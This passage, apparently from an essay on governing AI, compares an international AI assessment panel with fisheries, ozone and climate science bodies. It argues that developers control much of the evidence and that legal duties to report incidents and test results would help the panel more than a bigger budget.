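Short cycles have worked elsewhere: ICES can advise on mackerel every year because it has a published rule that turns each new stock estimate into a recommended catch. Nobody has an equivalent rule for AI, partly because researchers do not agree on what to measure. The panel reports that AI capabilities are growing faster than the ability to measure them. More frequent briefs would help, but the experience of the atomic radiation committee and the IPCC shows that a heavier timetable can easily require more work than unpaid experts can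 do.

A bigger difference is who holds the evidence. Public agencies measure the ozone layer, and national laboratories sample fish because the law requires them to. Companies that build frontier AI systems hold much of the important evidence about them, such as training methods, internal tests and records of failures. The panel synthesises existing research and has no power to demand this information. Tucker and colleagues observe that the preliminary report criticises developers' own safety assessments but relies on developers' benchmark scores for many of its claims about capabilities.

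The ozone treaty faced a similar problem. In Parson's account, companies told assessors little of use about substitutes for CFCs until the 1987 limits gave them a reason to look for solutions together. AI companies face no comparable international limit. Some will share information to improve their reputations or shape the rules, but they can choose what to share. A larger budget would not give the panel access to the rest. Legal duties to report incidents and test results, such as those Britain's proposal might lead to, would do more, just as the EU's sampling rules supply ICES with data that its customers' fees could not buy.
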